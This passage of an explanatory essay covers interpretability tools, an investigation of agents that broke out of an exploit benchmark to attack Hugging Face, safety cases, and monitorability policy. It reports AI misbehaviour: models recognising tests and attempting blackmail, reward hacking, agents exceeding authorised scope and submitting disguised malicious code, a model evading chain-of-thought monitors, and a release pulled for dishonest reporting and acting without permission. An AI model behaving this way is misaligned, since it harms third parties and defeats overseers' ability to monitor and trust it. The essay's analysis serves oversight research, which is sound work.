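The model normally uses the output weights to choose its next token, so the top words on the list are those that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lists for Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

These word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but much unwritten reasoning seems to depend on them. When the researchers removed the ten strongest at each point in the text, across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, which fits the idea that written reasoning serves as working memory.

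They compare this part of the activations to the "global workspace" in a theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, a walk-through by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reproduces a small example on an open model and finds no evidence either way on that question.

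### A model that recognised the test

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on safety tests. In one of them, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lists contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments about artificial situations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model had not attempted blackmail in any of the 180 original runs, so an evaluator who saw only those answers would have recorded a perfect result. After the removal, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for the model's good behaviour, though it still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs.

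The lists are harder to interpret than this example suggests. "Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.5 read invented search results, and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to plant a bug in a program and report it as a discovery. The word seems to refer to the scenario in the email test, to the search results in the second case, and to the model's own plan in the third. The researchers could distinguish these meanings because they had the rest of the transcript. They acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they are connected. It can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists.

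A comparison with an ordinary model is stronger evidence. The researchers gave 40 everyday coding requests to a model that had learned to hack its rewards and to a baseline without that training. When they made each response begin with "I", words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared often in the hacking model's lists and hardly ever in the baseline's. But these words were already common in the lists from an earlier version of the hacking model, which had only trained on documents about reward hacking and had not yet learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Finding such words may therefore show a disposition, or just familiarity with the subject, rather than a plan.

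A negative reading is also hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens's lists, and numbers appear only when somebody asks about the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic and warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. For example, an agent that has special-cased tests thousands of times in training may do it again without the lens showing it.

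### Choosing a method

Some newer methods produce whole sentences about an activation. One type trains a model to describe an activation and then to rebuild it from the description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains useful information, but individual statements in it can still be false. Gurnee and colleagues compare the main options:

| Method | What it gives the reader | Cost | Main weakness |
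|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen property | Low, but needs labelled examples | May detect information the model doesn't use |
| Sparse dictionary | A large set of features, found automatically | High | Each feature still needs interpreting |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | Low once the matrices exist | Leaves out relations and many longer concepts |
| Description in sentences | Claims about what the activation represents | Much higher than the lens | May state things that aren't in the activation |

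The comparison doesn't put these costs in hours or dollars, and such figures seem to be rare for interpretability work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that explanations of models' internal workings can be unreliable. Because of similar doubts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in December 2025 that researchers should put less effort into explaining a network completely and more into concrete problems where they can measure progress, and should try simple methods first.

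To compare the methods fairly on the shop's agent, as that advice suggests, the developer could give 1,000 runs whose outcome she knows to a probe, the lens, and a monitor that reads the code and the chain of thought. She would then count the shortcuts each one caught and the honest repairs it wrongly flagged. If the monitor caught nearly all the shortcuts, the activations would add little. They would be much more useful for detecting behaviour such as sandbagging, which may not show in either the result or the text.

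### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had the following:

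| Material or access | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits |
| Transcripts with the unedited chain of thought | About 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long |
| Messages and files from the agents' main board | More than 70,000 |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Model behind about 95% of the agents | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the rest | Use for analysis, with about $400,000 of free computation |

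The computation costs about $300 per transcript. Reading all the transcripts by hand was not feasible. If they averaged three million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a century.

### What the written reasoning explained

The agents' behaviour would have been puzzling to anyone who saw only their actions. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They worked out within hours how to generate the expected answers anyway, but kept going for days.

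According to their messages and reasoning, the agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

The attack grew out of this search. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60%. About 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An outsider who knew only that agents being tested had broken into a company holding related data might well have guessed they were stealing answers.

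The transcripts also show that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few limited what they did on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to take part. A search through all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did.

### Reasons that nobody could test

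The figures for the agents' motives are based on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications of what they wrote. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, but there are good reasons to accept the general picture. The agents wrote openly about their misconduct, a search found no sign that they had shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer, and they worked hard on projects that make sense only if they were concerned about the scorer.

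But an agent's stated reason for an action can leave out the real cause, and the usual way to find that cause is to change something and run the model again. For example, investigators could have told new copies that nobody would read their transcripts, and seen whether they still joined the attack. They could also have looked at the activations when an agent decided to join. Both tests require the model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The company said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

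So the inquiry could describe the agents' reasons much better than it could test them. It also did not establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse.

### Relying on another model to read

Sol's agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only part of it, and they found serious mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's account also failed to make clear that an agent in the attack was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues say that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript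 it was reading.

Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators also had to consider whether Sol might mislead them. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. One of the investigators wrote in a post, reproduced by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the models that helped them. The investigator also wrote that they had a fairly good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned on some important topics, and that they expected such work to get harder.

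The investigation would probably have been harder if the agents had been more guarded. If an agent could have planned the attack without writing anything down, or kept its motives out of its chain of thought, the investigators would have had only its actions and messages to work from. The messages were often cryptic. For example, "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed much of the work, but until their third visit the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

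### What has to exist beforehand

The investigators' understanding depended heavily on which transcripts they received. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they found the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the initial set of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

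For the third visit, OpenAI chose transcripts by a simpler rule, providing those of all the agents it could find that had used the main board. The investigators could now trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. They had not been able to work out how the large joint projects had developed until then. An inquiry should therefore start with records selected by a simple rule and a way to test whether they are complete.

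Several other problems would have been easier to prevent than to fix afterwards. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from clues such as a date in a command's output. Some records were also unreliable, which is a reason to store copies where agents can't change them. A company that expects to use a model to analyse incidents can first test it on transcripts whose contents people already know, as it would any other evaluator.

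A developer who keeps the exact text and the model's weights can recompute the activations later, so the important thing is to preserve the model and give investigators a secure way to run it. Storing the activations themselves would be impractical. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer produces a million numbers for each token, or about 2 megabytes, so the activations for a transcript of five million tokens would take up 10 terabytes.

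Earlier versions of the model are worth keeping too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, an examination that could take weeks or months. Gurnee and colleagues could tell at which stage of training the deception-related words appeared only because they had a saved version of the model from each stage.

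OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, which came out in August, and it limited direct quotations from the chain of thought to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that the report marks every redaction important to their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for sharing so much. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wants a neutral body that controls what it publishes and has access like that of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The commenter suggests that the law should require this for serious incidents if companies won't agree to it voluntarily.

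## Deciding how much performance to give up

Complete records and preserved models help investigators after an AI system has done damage. Before that, somebody has to choose which system to use, and the system whose work is easiest to check may not be the most accurate. For ordinary work, a short calculation shows how much accuracy is worth giving up. This calculation works badly for the most serious risks, which developers have to handle in other ways.

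### Choosing between two systems

Suppose the online shop's maintainer can use either of two coding agents and has measured how well her evaluators judge each one's work. All the numbers are invented:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are right | 92% | 85% |
| Right changes that evaluators approve | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong changes that evaluators approve | 50% | 20% |
| Approved right changes, per 1,000 | 782 | 765 |
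| Approved wrong changes, per 1,000 | 40 | 30 |

Count an approved right change as 1, an approved wrong one as −*L*, and a rejected one as 0. Then 1,000 changes are worth

*A: 782 − 40L*

*B: 765 − 30L*

With B, she gets 17 fewer right changes but 10 fewer wrong ones, so B is better when *L* exceeds 17 ÷ 10, or 1.7. If a right change saves her an hour, she should choose B when a wrong one takes more than an hour and 42 minutes to find and repair.

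This assumes that somebody checks every change. If she accepted all of A's changes unread, she would get 920 right ones and 80 wrong ones. Accepting them unread is better than checking either system's work as long as *L* is below 3.1. Above that, using B and checking its work is best until *L* passes 25.5, when she should use neither system. Checking A's work is never the best choice with these numbers. If each check takes three minutes of her time, she should accept A's work unread up to an *L* of 4.1. So it can make sense to let changes skip human review, as many did at the company that He and colleagues studied, but only where mistakes do little harm.

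The answer is very sensitive to the error rates. If evaluators check every change, then altering one number at a time gives:

| Alteration | B is better when |
|---|---|
| None | *L* is above 1.7 |
| Evaluators approve 60% of A's wrong changes | *L* is above 0.9 |
| Evaluators approve 40% of A's wrong changes | *L* is above 8.5 |
| Evaluators approve 35% of A's wrong changes | never |
| Evaluators approve 25% of B's wrong changes | *L* is above 6.8 |
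| B is right 88% of the time | always |
| B is right 80% of the time | never |

A small trial can't settle such a choice. If the maintainer tested her evaluators on 50 of A's wrong changes and they approved half, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. At 64%, B is better once *L* exceeds 0.8, but at 36% it is never better.

### Where the calculation fails

The average result from a trial can miss a rare disaster. Suppose one in 100,000 of A's changes exposes every customer's card details, causing a loss equal to the gains from a million good changes. Averaged over all of A's changes, that is a loss of 10 good changes' value per change, far more than A earns. Yet a trial of 1,000 changes would have a 99% chance of containing no such case. If the disaster bankrupts the shop, later gains also can't make up the loss.

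Errors may also occur together. If A's 40 approved mistakes all result from one misread accounting rule, they could reach customers in the same week. Requiring a second reviewer's approval would reduce the share of B's wrong changes that get through from 20% to 4% if the reviewers erred independently, but the share would stay at 20% if both missed the same mistakes.

The calculation also treats the evaluators' error rates as fixed, although the system can change them. B loses its advantage once evaluators approve more than 27% of its wrong changes, because more bad work then gets through than with A. That is a rise of only seven percentage points, and in Wen and colleagues' trial, training raised the rate by 18 points or more. If a system recognises a trial and behaves better in it, the measured rates may be a poor guide to ordinary work.

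### Arguing that a whole model is safe enough

A developer deciding whether to train or release a large model faces all these problems and also lacks a good estimate of *L*. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

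For AI systems, Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, lists four possible arguments, from the easiest to make to the hardest:

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it from causing one |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably would not choose to |
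| Deference | Another AI system, which people have reason to trust, vouches for it |

Developers have mostly argued that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe, which becomes harder to argue as models improve. Schulz proposes a control argument, in which the developer shows that the model can't cause the catastrophe without written reasoning, and that a monitor will notice any written reasoning that would enable it to. For example, if the danger is that a model copies itself to an outside server, researchers would test whether it can do so without a chain of thought, then whether it can plan the copying in writing without alerting the monitor.

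Both parts are hard to test. A model that isn't allowed to use its chain of thought can still work through a problem in its answer, so a careless test would overestimate what it can do without writing out its reasoning. A test could also underestimate this ability if it leaves out filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 500 that researchers gave Astra, or if the model fails on purpose.

To test the monitor, Schulz would give the model every kind of help a prompt can contain, including a description of the monitor and strategies for evading it. This is strict, but a widely used model may well come across research papers that describe such strategies. Enough reinforcement learning against a monitor can defeat it completely. The developer therefore has to argue that ordinary training never put that much pressure on the model, and Schulz calls how to compare the two rigorously an open problem.

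Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trying to escape has a 1% chance of succeeding without writing out a plan and a 4% chance of getting a written plan past the monitor. The developer can then say that an attempt has at most a 5% chance of succeeding unnoticed. If a later model has a 10% chance of escaping without writing out a plan, better monitoring of its chain of thought can't bring the risk below 10%. GPT-6 Astra's results weaken both parts of this argument, because it can do more without writing and is better at evading monitors that read only its reasoning.

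There is also a gap between the two parts, because a harmful task may require written notes without requiring incriminating ones. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the model to someone planning a revolution who knows that the secret police will read her notebook, but who can still use it to write down train times. A developer would have to show that the monitor could recognise the plan from harmless-looking notes, or that it would catch the resulting actions.

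### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case can also come before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most capable). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

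According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model to write training data or grade other models, so they could undo its influence.

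These rules are sensible, but a veto helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad argument, and a safety case may be long, technical and partly written by AI. A company could test its reviewers the way the maintainer tests hers, by including some safety cases with known faults and counting how many the reviewers approve.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow model releases. It had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

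OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, but gives no figure. In another post, OpenAI reported that many training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. So at least one leading developer has accepted delays and extra computation for safety, but we can't infer that it would also choose a less capable model for the sake of more readable reasoning.

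### Why the choice depends on rivals

A developer that switches to a more efficient but less readable model keeps the savings. If people can no longer tell what such models are doing, the resulting harm can fall on everyone, including other developers. Suppose that switching earns a developer 3 points, and that each switch costs both it and its only rival 2 points in lost oversight. The developer's total is then:

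| | Rival stays readable | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays readable | 0 | −2 |
| Developer switches | +1 | −1 |

The developer gains a point by switching, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both switch and end up at −1, although both would have preferred to stay at 0.

The real incentives may be less bleak, because a developer also needs to monitor its own models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. The essay adds that irresponsible developers will face it too, since few people will want to use a system that has become unreliable. If a developer lost 4 points instead of 2 from its own switch, it would have no reason to switch.

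Beliefs about rivals can also matter. In a statement reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki responded to the report about Astra's architecture by saying he wanted to prevent a race started by confused reporting. In the table, a false report would make no difference, because developers gain by switching whatever their rivals do. His worry makes sense if developers would rather keep their systems readable as long as their rivals do the same. Reliable information about what rivals are doing might then be enough to prevent a race. If the table is closer to the truth, an agreement also needs penalties.

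In an earlier safety framework, quoted by AiNews, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised rigorous checks first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), concludes that coalitions are usually better placed to deal with AI risks than individual companies or countries.

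### Promises about monitorability

When it released Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This commitment is stronger than the 2025 recommendation by Korbak and colleagues that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. But OpenAI did not say what the limit was. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the commitment is too vague to set an example for other companies.

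The objection is right, because a company that hasn't stated its limit can say after each drop that it hasn't reached it. It could say this when a model's monitorability score falls from 0.80 to 0.70 in one release, and again when it falls to 0.62 in the next. A binding commitment would name the tests, the monitor, the minimum score and what happens if a model scores below it, and would let outsiders run the tests. The exception for new evidence of good behaviour would need to be just as precise.

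Several people at OpenAI want a commitment that covers all the leading developers. Tomek Korbak wants them to promise never to train a frontier-scale language model that nobody can monitor, and Jasmine Wang wants a shared standard against neuralese. Their colleague Joshua Achiam considers readable chains of thought too brittle a foundation for long-term safety and thinks coordinating everyone around them would be a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool is worth keeping while there is no replacement, even if it will eventually break.

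Shavit has the better argument for the next few years, but Achiam's point should affect what developers promise. A ban on neuralese would be fairly easy to state, but it would not stop better initial training from reducing monitorability. A minimum monitorability score would cover both causes of the decline, and developers could meet it by monitoring activations if chains of thought became useless.

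Since September, companies have moved towards common rules but have not published such a minimum. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal, reported on 1 December, that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed capability levels. OpenAI wants the first check to concern monitorability but has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass.

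OpenAI has also asked governments to act. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what models can do. Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce shared safety bars. The company's proposed international standards are milder. They would not automatically require licences or reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

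### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules about whether people can understand and oversee AI systems, but they apply mainly to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants:

| Article | Main requirement for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Organisations that use the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
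| 14, human oversight | People must be able to oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to trust it too much, and overriding or stopping it |
| 86, right to an explanation | People whom certain decisions significantly affect can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Most of these requirements in the EU AI Act do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The right to an explanation may apply sooner, because it is in a separate chapter that was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

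The Stack suggests that Astra's lower monitorability could be a problem for European organisations. It cites the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques and its requirement that high-risk systems keep logs. But a model can become harder to monitor without using such techniques, and a complete log doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the plan behind the logged actions.

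The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and California has its own law on frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company approaches both laws. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get round oversight. Neither law sets a minimum level of monitorability.

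The shop's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, so Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not help the maintainer. Even a bank could have clear instructions, full logs, a stop button and trained loan officers who still approve half of the system's wrong decisions. Article 13 requires information about the system's accuracy, but the Act does not limit how often overseers may approve its mistakes. A rejected applicant could also receive a clear explanation that omits the real reason for the decision. Regulators could interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring a trial with known answers, but the Act does not explicitly require one.
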